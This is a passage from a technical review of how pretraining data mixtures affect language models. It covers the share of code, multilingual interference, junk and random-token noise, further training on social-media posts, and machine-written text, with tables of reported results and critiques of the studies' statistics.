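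The models trained on more code were better at working out which word played which role. The team checked whether code had simply taught the models to close their brackets, but the share of code made little difference to how many formulas had balanced brackets.

Arithmetic also improved. On multiple-choice questions with five-digit numbers, fitted accuracy in the additive setting rose from 19% without code to 39% when code was half the mixture. Longer training could explain some of that gain. But accuracy also rose in the competitive setting until code made up 40% to 50% of the mixture, then fell, so up to that point code helped arithmetic more than the prose it replaced.

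The clearest harm was on a test of English grammar, in which the fine-tuned models had to turn active sentences into passive ones. The fitted lines give these accuracies:

| Training data | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 132 billion prose | 78%, 89% or 91%, depending on the line |
| 66 billion prose + 66 billion code | 69% |
| 132 billion prose + 132 billion code | 64% |
| 264 billion prose | 82% |

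The last two rows are a competitive comparison, so the prose-only model's lead shows only that code is worth less than prose for this task. But adding code to 132 billion tokens of prose also made the model worse than one trained on that prose alone, which points to interference. The model with code does not seem to be short of prose, since the line for prose-only models also slopes downward, meaning that more prose did not help. The two half-code models score about the same, although one saw twice as much prose as the other. This suggests that prose's share matters more than its amount, as it would if the corpora compete for capacity.

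Still, this is weak evidence of interference. All three lines start from the same mixture, pure prose, but their estimates of its accuracy range from 78% to 91%, so straight lines fit the results badly. The paper also lists R², the proportion of the variation that a line explains, but its values are closest to 1 where the lines are flattest, so the column probably gives the proportion left unexplained. If so, the share of code explains about 28% of the variation in the competitive setting but only 3% in the additive one, which could easily be noise. Petty and colleagues also measured performance on tasks rather than loss on held-out prose, so even a real effect might be specific to such tasks.

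The evidence on knowledge comes from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, from which the team removed those about code. On general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, fitted accuracy in the additive setting fell from 24% without code to 19% when code made up half the data. The slope was also negative in the competitive setting. The team highlights three other tasks as harmed by code, but on one of them, which tests whether a model understands an indirect answer, the additive slope was slightly positive (0.006). The team also found these tasks by looking for negative slopes, and among so many tasks, some would slope downward by chance.

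To test whether the overall pattern was due to chance, Petty and colleagues shuffled the code shares within each task and recomputed the slopes. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006), but the mean and lower quartile did not differ significantly. These results suggest that code affects some tasks and that the tasks it helps most gain more than chance would predict. They do not show that the average task improved, so they do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that code tends to improve performance in aggregate and is "on balance helpful". The tests also do not show that the tasks with the lowest slopes did worse than chance would predict, which weakens the case that code harms knowledge.

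### How much code is too much

Aryabumi and colleagues provide better evidence on knowledge. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100%. They measured reasoning as the average of 11 benchmarks, including reading questions and sentence completion, and knowledge with two sets of factual questions.

Reasoning scores were highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model. They held up until about 75% code, then dropped quickly to 18.3% below the text-only model at 100% code. Knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

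So in the plain test of proportions, code reduced knowledge, just as it did in Petty and colleagues' experiment. The improvements in the paper's abstract, 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in knowledge, come from a different comparison. That model trained on half code and half text for 200 billion tokens, then on 10% code for another 200 billion. The team compared it with a model that trained on text alone for 400 billion. They later gave each model a final 40 billion tokens of high-quality data, 20% of it code, while lowering the learning rate:

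| Main training | Text / code (billion tokens) | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reasoning after final stage | Knowledge after final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 / 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code throughout | 200 / 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 | 53.2 | 11.1 |
| Half code, then 10% | 280 / 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 54.9 | 10.9 |

The 4.2% gain in knowledge is a rise from 9.5 to 9.9. It disappears after the final stage of training, and the lead in reasoning shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.8. The text-only model nearly caught up after seeing only 8 billion tokens of code, along with other good data. The winning recipe also changed when the model saw most of its code during training, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of the share of code alone.

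The two experiments therefore agree more than their summaries suggest. Large shares of code reduce factual knowledge, while moderate shares help with arithmetic, formal structure and some reasoning tests. The best share depends on the task. It was about a quarter for Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning tests and nearly half for Petty and colleagues' arithmetic. A quarter code reduces knowledge only slightly, probably because additional text brings diminishing returns. Cutting the text from 200 billion tokens to 150 billion lowered the knowledge score by 3.4%, and cutting it to 50 billion lowered the score by a further 28% of its original value. Displacement could explain this whole pattern, but showing whether interference added to it would require runs on the smaller amounts of text alone.

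They also trained models with 2.8 billion parameters, which scored nearly three times as high on knowledge as the smaller ones. At this larger size, however, they compare only recipes that contain code. Models trained on half code throughout again did worse on reasoning and knowledge than models whose training ended mostly on text, but much better at programming. They varied the share of code in finer steps only at 470 million parameters, so the 25% figure may not hold for larger models.

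Models trained mostly on code start out poor at natural language. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), further training on prose about software engineering improved such models' general language understanding. This suggests that their weakness came from too little training on prose rather than an inability to learn it. The study did not test whether the additional prose made them worse at programming.

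### Different effects on neighbouring tasks

A more recent experiment suggests that an average over reasoning tests can hide opposite effects. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures, then tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after supervised fine-tuning. The mixtures combined three collections of web pages with three sets of proportions:

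| Code | Web pages | Curated sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% |

Accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday physical understanding, fell as code increased. The correlation between code and accuracy was −0.77 for PIQA in the one-billion-parameter model, and −0.80 or stronger for HellaSwag at both model sizes. For SIQA, which asks about social situations, the correlation was 0.51 in the larger model. Two other tests of common sense had correlations of 0.24 and 0.35. Fan and colleagues suggest that code harms physical reasoning because it contains no descriptions of the physical world, but may help more abstract reasoning.

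The design cannot support that explanation. Whenever code rises by 10 points, web text falls by 20 and curated text rises by 10, so a correlation of −0.80 with code is also a correlation of +0.80 with web text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of a description of an everyday scene, so losing web pages could easily explain the fall without any effect of code. Every mixture contains at least 25% code, so the experiment also cannot show whether a model needs code at all.

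The evidence for the positive correlations is weaker still. With nine mixtures, a correlation must be larger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The negative correlations for HellaSwag and PIQA meet that threshold, but none of the three positive ones does.

The same problem affects the changes of sign between model sizes. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code went from 0.12 in the small model to −0.68 in the large one. The first correlation is indistinguishable from zero and the second barely passes the threshold, and the study covered 40 combinations of benchmark and model size. Heavily filtered educational web pages also seemed to reverse their effect. Compared with a less filtered collection, they raised accuracy on a group of four such inference tests by 5.0 points in the small model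 and lowered it by 4.4 points in the large one. However, one of those four tests has only 56 questions, and the two sets of mixtures drew their code from different collections. These results are a reason to test a mixture at more than one model size, but they are not good evidence that code's effect reverses.

The differences between mixtures persisted after fine-tuning, but how much depended on the test. For HellaSwag, accuracy before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.99 across the nine mixtures. The average correlation over all benchmarks in the larger model was 0.59. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the correlation was −0.43, so the mixtures that did best after pretraining tended to do worse than others after fine-tuning.

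### Why the rest of the mixture matters

All of these experiments test how code affects a model in general. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) shows why that effect may depend on the rest of the mixture. It compares sources within a mixture that is mostly code, rather than comparing code with prose. Ordinary Python always made up 70% of the training tokens. The other 30% varied and could contain instruction data (programming requests with solutions) or two sets of artificial tasks. One set had 12 exercises related to programming, such as predicting the output of a tiny program or finding a path through a maze. The other had 15 standard tests, such as copying a sequence of digits.

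Rubin trained small models, each using about 180 million parameters per token, on about 16 billion tokens. After a fixed fine-tuning stage, each model had 20 attempts at each of the 164 programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval. Varying the slice between the programming exercises and the instruction data gave these results:

| Exercises in the slice | Instruction data in the slice | Problems solved at least once |
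|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 26 (15.9%) |
| 75% | 25% | 31 (18.9%) |
| 50% | 50% | 34 (20.7%) |
| 25% | 75% | 37 (22.6%) |
| 0% | 100% | 32 (19.5%) |

A model trained on Python alone solved 27 problems. The exercises therefore helped when they filled a quarter of the slice and slightly hurt when they filled all of it. Displacement would again explain this, since the model learns something useful from a few exercises, but further ones replace instruction data from which it would have learned more.

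The differences are small, though. The harm amounts to one problem, and the best mixture beat pure instruction data by five problems. Three other mixtures solved four to six more problems than the Python-only model, but Rubin's uncertainty intervals for those differences all include zero. The evidence for the peak is somewhat better when each model gets only five attempts, because the best mixture then stands out more clearly from its neighbours. But instruction data also had an advantage, because Rubin used the same collection for fine-tuning.

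The experiment is a stronger reason for caution about using loss to choose a mixture, because a model can learn a corpus well without getting better at anything else. For each artificial task, Rubin tested whether its loss fell faster when it received more training tokens. The loss did fall faster for 10 of the 12 exercises but only 4 of the 15 standard tests, or 6 and 2 after a correction for testing so many tasks. Although the exercises are excellent training data by this measure, a slice made entirely of them was no better for programming than plain Python.

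Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an automatic scheduler, made this mistake. It uses recent losses to predict which data will reduce loss the most over the next stretch of training, here 1,000 updates, and gives that data a larger share. When Rubin let ADO divide the slice freely, it cut instruction data to under 5% of the slice within the first 5,000 updates and to just over 1% by the end. The resulting models solved 4, 8 and 18 fewer problems than models trained on the corresponding fixed mixtures. When Rubin fixed the shares of the three sources and let ADO choose only among the tasks within each, the models solved two to five fewer.

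Part of the problem was ADO's short planning horizon. In two runs twice as long, it began to restore the instruction data after about 90,000 updates, but the shorter runs had ended at 60,000. A longer horizon might have helped, but ADO's objective would still not have included programming ability after fine-tuning, which Rubin wanted to improve.

### Which properties of code help

The benefit of code might come from its syntax, from the step-by-step procedures it describes, or from the prose in its comments. Aryabumi and colleagues varied the training data of models trained on code alone. Replacing 10% of the code with machine-written Python problems with verified solutions improved reasoning by 9% and programming by 45%. Replacing 15% with notebooks and discussions about code improved reasoning by 6.3% but lowered programming scores by 9.4%. The 6.3% gain may come largely from ordinary prose,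 which was otherwise scarce in the training data.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, made a much more detailed comparison but studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They ran 3,331 experiments on existing models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their code data was 120,000 programming tasks with solutions in ten languages, all written by another language model. They altered the solutions in various ways and compared the fine-tuned models.

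Nearly every alteration lowered scores. Changes to the structure of the code, such as removing all the spaces and line breaks, lowered them more than changes to its meaning, such as renaming variables or shuffling comments. The gap was largest on mathematics and programming. Outside code generation, however, pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat the original code, even though Waheed and colleagues count both as structural changes. Versions with misleading content often did nearly as well as the original. These formats share a visible layout of steps, branches and loops with working code, so the layout may matter more than the exact syntax or whether the program runs.

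Models trained on the same solutions rewritten as numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. This comparison tests the effect of form better than the paper's main comparison between code and prose, in which the two datasets also contained different questions. The programming language made less difference. Python tended to be best for language tasks, and Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

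These findings may not apply to pretraining. The models had already learned from enormous corpora, so fine-tuning on code may have drawn out abilities they had rather than taught them new ones. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* tested pretraining directly by removing either code or mathematics from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. It found that pure code does not directly improve reasoning, and suggests that earlier studies may have credited code with gains that came partly from documents combining code, prose and mathematics. Petty and colleagues left the comments in their code and suspected that seeing a program next to an explanation of it was part of what helped. In Waheed and colleagues' experiments, however, changes to comments and names mattered less than changes to layout. Both could be right, because a model that learned in pretraining how programs relate to their explanations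 needs comments less during fine-tuning.

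## Many languages in one model

Developers of a multilingual model face the same question as developers of a model for code and prose, but they may want to add hundreds of corpora instead of one. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues trained models on progressively larger sets of languages and tested them on tasks in 16 languages. In a model of fixed size, adding languages helped at first, especially for languages with little text of their own, but eventually made the model worse at each language. The researchers called this the curse of multilinguality.

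Three things can cause such a decline. Within a fixed token budget, adding languages leaves fewer tokens for the existing ones, which is displacement. Languages also compete for the model's capacity, as rare skills do in Dai and Zheng's theory. Finally, most multilingual models split all their text with one shared vocabulary of word pieces. As more languages share it, fewer pieces suit each language, so its words break into more tokens. Rust and colleagues suggested in 2021 that poor splitting might explain the curse by itself.

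### Thousands of small models

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues ruled out two of these causes by design. They trained more than 8,400 multilingual models with up to 45 million parameters, each built around one of 252 target languages. The target language always kept its own vocabulary and a fixed amount of text, from one million to one billion tokens. The team added up to a billion tokens from ten other languages. In this additive setting, any harm to the target language is interference.

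They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text a monolingual model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. When the target language had only a million tokens, adding similar languages helped the largest models as much as 33% more target-language text would have, and adding dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more would have. When the target language had a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt the largest models as much as deleting 63% of the target-language text would have, and the smallest as much as deleting 88%.

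Those last figures make the harm look larger than it is. Models this small gain little from extra text once they have hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a huge number of tokens. Still, the harm was consistent, and it was smaller in larger models, which suggests that limited capacity was the cause. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) found little evidence that a second language degrades the first in small models, though models of that size score near chance on many tests.

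### Which languages help each other

The most extensive measurements come from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To test a pair of languages, the team trained a two-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of the target language. They then trained a second model on equal parts of the target and another language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. Their transfer score simplifies to:

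score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs) / (42 billion)

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has seen 42 billion in the target language, so the other language made no difference and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the other language interfered and the score is −0.5.

| Pair | Shared script | Shared family | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
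| Spanish added to Portuguese | yes | yes | helps |
| English added to Chinese | no | no | harms |
| French and Spanish | yes | yes | similar effects in both directions |
| Russian and Vietnamese | no | no | very different effects in the two directions |

The team directly tested pairs drawn from ten languages. They estimated the rest of a table covering 38 languages from runs that used less compute, in which they trained an existing multilingual model further on one language and tracked its loss on the others. Across the whole table, how much language A helps B barely predicts how much B helps A (correlation −0.11). English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, the most of any language.

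Most pairs interfere to some extent. Pairs that share a script scored −0.23 on average, which on the scale above means the bilingual model needs about 12% more target-language text. Pairs that do not share a script averaged −0.39, which means about 20% more. Interfering pairs scored closer to zero in larger models.

In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) tested every pair among 83 languages in small encoders, models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Only Bosnian benefited from a partner, gaining slightly from Croatian. But the team trained every model for the same number of steps, so a language in a pair presumably got about half the training it got alone, and this displacement could account for much of the harm.

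Comparisons between partners are more informative, because every partner takes about the same share. The team picked partners that had caused little or much interference in the small models and trained 24-layer models on the same pairs. The next table gives their accuracy at recognising what a user's request is for:

| Language tested | Alone | With low-interference partners | With high-interference partners |
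|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.8% | 43.3% (Kurmanji), 42.1% (Malagasy) | 39.9% (Tamil), 40.5% (Malayalam) |
| Burmese | 52.9% | 51.1% (Malagasy), 50.9% (French) | 49.9% (Telugu), 50.5% (Tamil) |
| Dutch | 44.6% | 43.3% (Hausa), 43.7% (French) | 41.0% (Amharic), 42.1% (Xhosa) |

The studies differ on what makes one language help another in training. Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script or a language family helps, and that script matters more. Alastruey and colleagues found that script matters but family does not. Chang and colleagues found that similar syntax explained 24% of the variation in results, and that vocabulary overlap and geographic closeness together added only two percentage points.

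Differences in vocabulary may explain this. The two studies that favour script used one vocabulary for all languages, so languages with the same script could share many word pieces. Chang and colleagues gave the target language its own vocabulary. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models read images of text and have no vocabulary of word pieces, and adding languages in a shared script did as much harm as adding languages in new scripts.

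The amount of text also matters, and in Chang and colleagues' experiment it determined whether other languages helped or harmed. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages and on languages written in Cyrillic, with either English or Russian as the main partner. English worked as well as Russian when the partner made up no more than half of the mixture. Russian was slightly better once the partner's share reached about 60%, which left little text in the other languages. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss. Relatedness therefore seems to matter most for languages with little text. For languages with plenty of text, Chang and colleagues found that similar partners did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones.

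Fine-tuning shows a similar asymmetry, but this is only an analogy because the models already know the languages. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on a task in one language and tested them in ten others. Spanish gained the most from training in other languages, and Hindi and Bengali gained the least.

### Fewer tokens, limited capacity or a shared vocabulary

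Foroutan and colleagues tested the effect of how developers divide tokens among languages. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. In one version, each language's share was proportional to its available text. In the other, the team used temperature sampling, which raises each language's amount of text to a power below one, here 1/3.3. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another then gets only about eight times as many tokens. The loss on English was:

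| Other languages | Proportional shares | Temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With proportional shares, adding languages had no visible effect on English. However, most of the added languages received very few tokens. This shows that including 400 languages does little harm, but not that a model can learn 400 languages well without any of them harming the others.

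With temperature sampling, the model got slightly worse at English even though the amount of English text stayed the same. Foroutan and colleagues suggest this happened because text in the small languages was noisier and replaced some of the text in languages such as German and French, which help English. The loss on the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. The rise was smaller when the team added new languages but kept each existing language's tokens constant, so part of it came from the existing languages having fewer tokens.

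The best evidence on capacity comes from Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. A mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer, and in this study each token passed through only one of them. Adding experts gives the model more parameters in which to store information while the computation per token stays about the same. Dag and colleagues trained models on either 12 or 200 languages and compared their losses on the same 12, at points where those languages had received equal numbers of tokens:

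| Experts | Rise in loss from training on 200 languages instead of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

The 12 languages kept their tokens and all the models used the same vocabulary, so neither displacement nor vocabulary can explain the rise. Extra storage removed 83% of the rise, as expected if the languages compete for capacity. In three repeats at one model size, with different random seeds, it removed 84%, 83% and 66%. The team also adjusted the training recipe for the number of experts, so storage may not account for the whole improvement.

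Longpre and colleagues trained models on one language each and found that those with a multilingual vocabulary generally needed more compute to reach the same loss than those with a vocabulary made for that language. The extra compute was greatest for English. A multilingual vocabulary also makes token counts harder to compare across languages, because the same number of tokens holds less text in a language whose words are split into more pieces.

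But vocabulary cannot fully explain the curse. Chang and colleagues found that adding languages did harm even when the target language's vocabulary was held constant. The models that take images of text as input also got worse with more languages, even though each language kept the same amount of data. A larger model of that kind recovered all the losses.

### How much larger the model must be

Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on each language when all languages have equal shares:

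loss = constant + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the model size and D is the number of tokens per language. A, B, α and β are fitted numbers. The first fraction represents limited capacity and grows as languages are added. The second represents limited data and shrinks, because languages help one another.

By this formula, supporting four times as many languages without raising the loss takes the least compute if the model is 1.4 times as large and trains on 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Suppose a model with one billion parameters has trained on ten languages with 10 billion tokens each. For 40 languages, it would need 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens, or about 6.9 billion per language. Compute would rise by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8, mostly to train on the new languages' text. *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026),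 a summary of the study, recommends a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as many tokens to double the number of languages.

A developer could instead keep the amount of text per language constant. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the capacity term by 4^0.11, or 1.165, and the data term by 4^−0.04, or 0.946. With invented starting values, the effect on a model of unchanged size depends on how long it has trained:

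| Training so far | Capacity term | Data term | Change in loss with four times the languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.016 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.000 |
| Long | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.011 |

The model doesn't need to be larger in the first two cases, but in the third it must be about 1.25 times as large to undo the harm. If the amount of text per language stays constant, the formula never requires a model more than 1.4 times as large, however long the training.

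Dag and colleagues observed this reversal. When trained on 200 languages, their models with 590 million active parameters (those used for each token) had a lower loss on the original 12 languages early in training but a higher loss later. With 32 experts, the reversal came after about 2.7 times as much compute.

They also estimated how much more compute a model with 32 experts would need to expand from 50 to 200 languages without growing in size. Restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times the compute, but 32 of those languages were still worse off than before. A run with 2.32 times the compute restored all 50. Both figures are well below 3.8, mainly because Dag and colleagues gave smaller shares to languages with little text. Protecting existing languages therefore takes less compute than bringing every new language up to the same standard.

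None of these estimates is safe to extend to the largest models. Longpre and colleagues' formula is based on mixtures of at most 50 languages. When Dag and colleagues tested their formula on a model with 21 billion stored parameters, the formula's typical error was 0.17, about twice the largest penalty in their table.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. But a model must also learn each language's words and grammar, which this result does not cover.

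### Where the studies disagree

Chang and colleagues found severe interference, while Foroutan and colleagues saw almost none when they added English to a fixed amount of text in 29 other languages. Chang and colleagues' largest models saw at most about 44 tokens per parameter, while Foroutan and colleagues' 1.1-billion-parameter model saw up to 205. This longer training cannot explain the difference, because by Longpre and colleagues' formula it should have made interference more visible.

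The number of languages each study started with explains more. Chang and colleagues went from one language to eleven, which raises the capacity term in the formula by 30%, while going from 29 languages to 30 raises it by only 0.4%. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes equal shares, and English made up as much as 60% of the mixture. Foroutan and colleagues' models were also more than 20 times as large, and every study that varied model size found less harm in larger models.

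Researchers also disagree about whether the other languages in a mixture matter. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues propose that the loss on a language family depends only on that family's own share of the mixture. Longpre and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on their training runs, and it explained 67% of the variation in loss. Their own formula, which counts text in other languages separately, explained 98%. A family's share is a useful first guide to its loss, but it misses much of the effect of the other languages.

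Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether introducing languages gradually reduces the competition. They trained three-billion-parameter models on all languages from the start, or started with English alone, with four major languages together, or with English followed by the other three. Each addition temporarily raised the loss on the earlier languages. The final loss on the remaining languages was about the same under every schedule. The loss on English was lower in the runs that started with it, but those runs also contained more English text.

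## Low-quality and machine-written text

Web pages contain a lot of text that developers don't want a model to learn, such as spam, garbled characters and product serial numbers. It may only take up space that better text could have filled, or it may also interfere with what the model learns from good text.

### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies, like those Gu and colleagues later used. One-eighth of the training tokens described a limited set of people, and the model saw each useful fact 100 times. The other seven-eighths were junk biographies from a pool of 100 million people, so many that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. The junk was added to the useful text, making training eight times as long, so any harm could not come from the model seeing less useful text.

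Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information about the useful people each model stored. The next table converts their ratios into approximate bits per parameter:

| Rest of the training data | Times the model saw each useful fact | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 |
| None | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| Junk | 300 | 0.33 |
| Junk | 600 | 0.67 |
| Junk | 1,000 | 0.77 |
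| Biographies of the same 1,000 people | 100 | 1.0 |
| Junk, with a label on the useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
| Junk, with a label on the useful text | 300 | 1.0 |

With 100 views of each fact, junk data cut the knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. Longer training recovered much of the loss. The paper reports a remaining loss of a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 views, but its baseline is a model trained without junk on only 100 views of each fact. The loss is a factor of about 2.6 when both models get 1,000 views.

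The junk did harm by constantly supplying new facts in the same form as the useful ones. It did not fill the model's storage, because the model remembered almost none of it. The volume of other text was not to blame either, since endless variations on the same 1,000 biographies did no harm. Even worthwhile text can have this effect. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, educational web pages also kept models from memorising rare facts.

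### Why a source label could help

As a remedy, Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 views of each fact, this reduced the loss in storage capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 views, the model stored as much as a model that saw each fact 100 times without junk. They gave the model no explanation of the token. Marking all the junk instead also worked, so the token only has to distinguish the two kinds of text.

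The two kinds of biography probably train the model in conflicting ways. In a useful biography, the person's name determines the birth city. In a junk biography, the model has hardly ever seen the name, so it can do no better than guess among the 200 possible cities, at a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. Every junk biography therefore pushes the model towards ignoring the name, and seven out of eight biographies are junk. A label reduces the conflict because the model can learn to use the name when the label is present and to guess when it is absent. This explanation is an inference, since Allen-Zhu and Li measured only what the models remembered.

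Real web pages already have a possible label, the address of the site. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document begins with its site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses ordinary documents so that the finished model also works without labels. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), earlier work found that adding web addresses or topics in pretraining improved results on several tasks, even though the models received no such labels when tested. The paper still treats it as an open question whether labels help in general. It studies them with artificial grammars because the many overlapping topics and styles of real text make the labels' influence hard to trace.

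Better benchmark scores also don't show that labels protect rare facts from junk. Testing this would require training models with and without junk, and with and without labels in each case. Web addresses are a much cruder label than Allen-Zhu and Li's token because a large site can host both excellent and worthless pages.

Some junk is so easy to recognise that it needs no label. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter models on web text in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the tokens were random. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. Part of this rise came from the noise displacing clean text, since the gap narrowed when the team compared models that had seen equal amounts of clean text. Their theoretical explanation assumes that no sequence of random tokens could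 also begin a real document. Under that assumption, a model can treat the two separately, much as it can with labelled biographies.

Ru and colleagues' results give little support to their warning that noise may still harm later tasks. On four text-classification tests, models trained with 20% random tokens averaged 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for clean training. The warning depends on a model trained with noise concentrated in a narrow range of the vocabulary. That model scored 69.8% with a simple linear classifier added, but matched the clean model with a slightly larger one.

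### Further training on social-media posts

The best-known claim that poor text damages a model comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took four finished models, trained them further on sets of posts from Twitter (now X), and then briefly instruction-tuned them. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and the models went through it three times.

The team defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement measure, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Under the quality measure, another language model separated junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, from thoughtful or informative posts.

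The effect was largest in Llama 3 8B with the engagement measure. The next table shows its accuracy on ARC-Challenge and its score on RULER. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, for which the model was told to write out its reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. The model in the first row had the instruction tuning but no further pretraining.

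| Further pretraining | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts without engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 (ordinary web pages) | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Junk lowered the science score by 20 points, but C4 lowered it by almost 11, so much of the damage would have happened without any junk. Random posts did no more harm than C4. On RULER, however, C4 lowered the score by less than 4 points and junk lowered it by 23, so the type of text clearly mattered there. Length is a likely cause, because a model learns little about using long texts from posts of under 30 tokens. When the team selected posts by length alone, the gap between junk and control on RULER was 16.9 points, nearly as large as the 18.7 points when it used both length and popularity. Popularity had more influence on the science questions.

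The models trained on junk also often stopped reasoning before they answered. This accounted for about three-quarters of the junk-trained Llama model's mistakes on the science questions. When the test did not ask for written reasoning, the gap between the junk-trained and control models shrank from 14.9 points to 4.6. Much of the apparent decline in reasoning may therefore be a habit of answering briefly. The habit was hard to undo, however, and after instruction tuning on ten times as many examples, the model was still about 17 points below its original science score. Further training on C4 helped less, which is unsurprising because C4 lowered the undamaged model's score.

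The size of the effect depended heavily on the learning rate and the model. With a learning rate one-tenth as high, the gap on RULER fell from 18.7 points to 4.3. In Qwen3 4B, another of the four models, the gap was only 0.8 points at the normal rate. Xing and colleagues also found a decline in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they compared it only with the original model, not with one trained on control posts, so the decline could have come from further training in general rather than from junk.

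Mixing in good text helped too, although how much depended on the definition of junk. With junk defined by quality, Llama scored 67.7 on the science questions after training on junk alone and 77.6 when one-fifth of the posts were good, slightly above its score with good posts only. With junk defined by engagement, its score rose more gradually as the share of junk fell. Pretraining mixtures always contain a lot of other text, so the experiment is better evidence of the danger of updating a finished model on a single poor source than of the effect of junk in a pretraining corpus.

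### Machine-written text

Text written by language models is usually fluent and orderly, but it may lack the variety of human writing or repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the last, a decline they called model collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that a single round of such training can do harm, even if only 1% of the data is machine-written.

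Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested a single round much more thoroughly. They trained over 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model produced the artificial text. It rewrote web pages in the style of an encyclopedia, rewrote them as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from keywords. The team mixed each type with unfiltered web pages and measured the loss on a varied set of English text:

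| Machine-written text | Used alone, compared with web pages | One-third of the mixture | Two-thirds of the mixture | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia style | no clear gain | better | better | about 30% |
| Questions and answers | no clear gain | better | better | about 50% in small runs, 30% in larger ones |
| Textbook chapters | clearly worse | better after about 20 billion tokens | worse | often under 5% in small runs, higher in larger ones |

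At larger training budgets, models given one-third rephrased text needed five to ten times less training to reach the same loss as models given web pages alone. The 30% figure for the best share is approximate, because Kang and colleagues tested 20% and 50% in their search for it but nothing in between, although their main experiment included 33%. It is safer to say that the best share lies somewhere between 20% and 50%.

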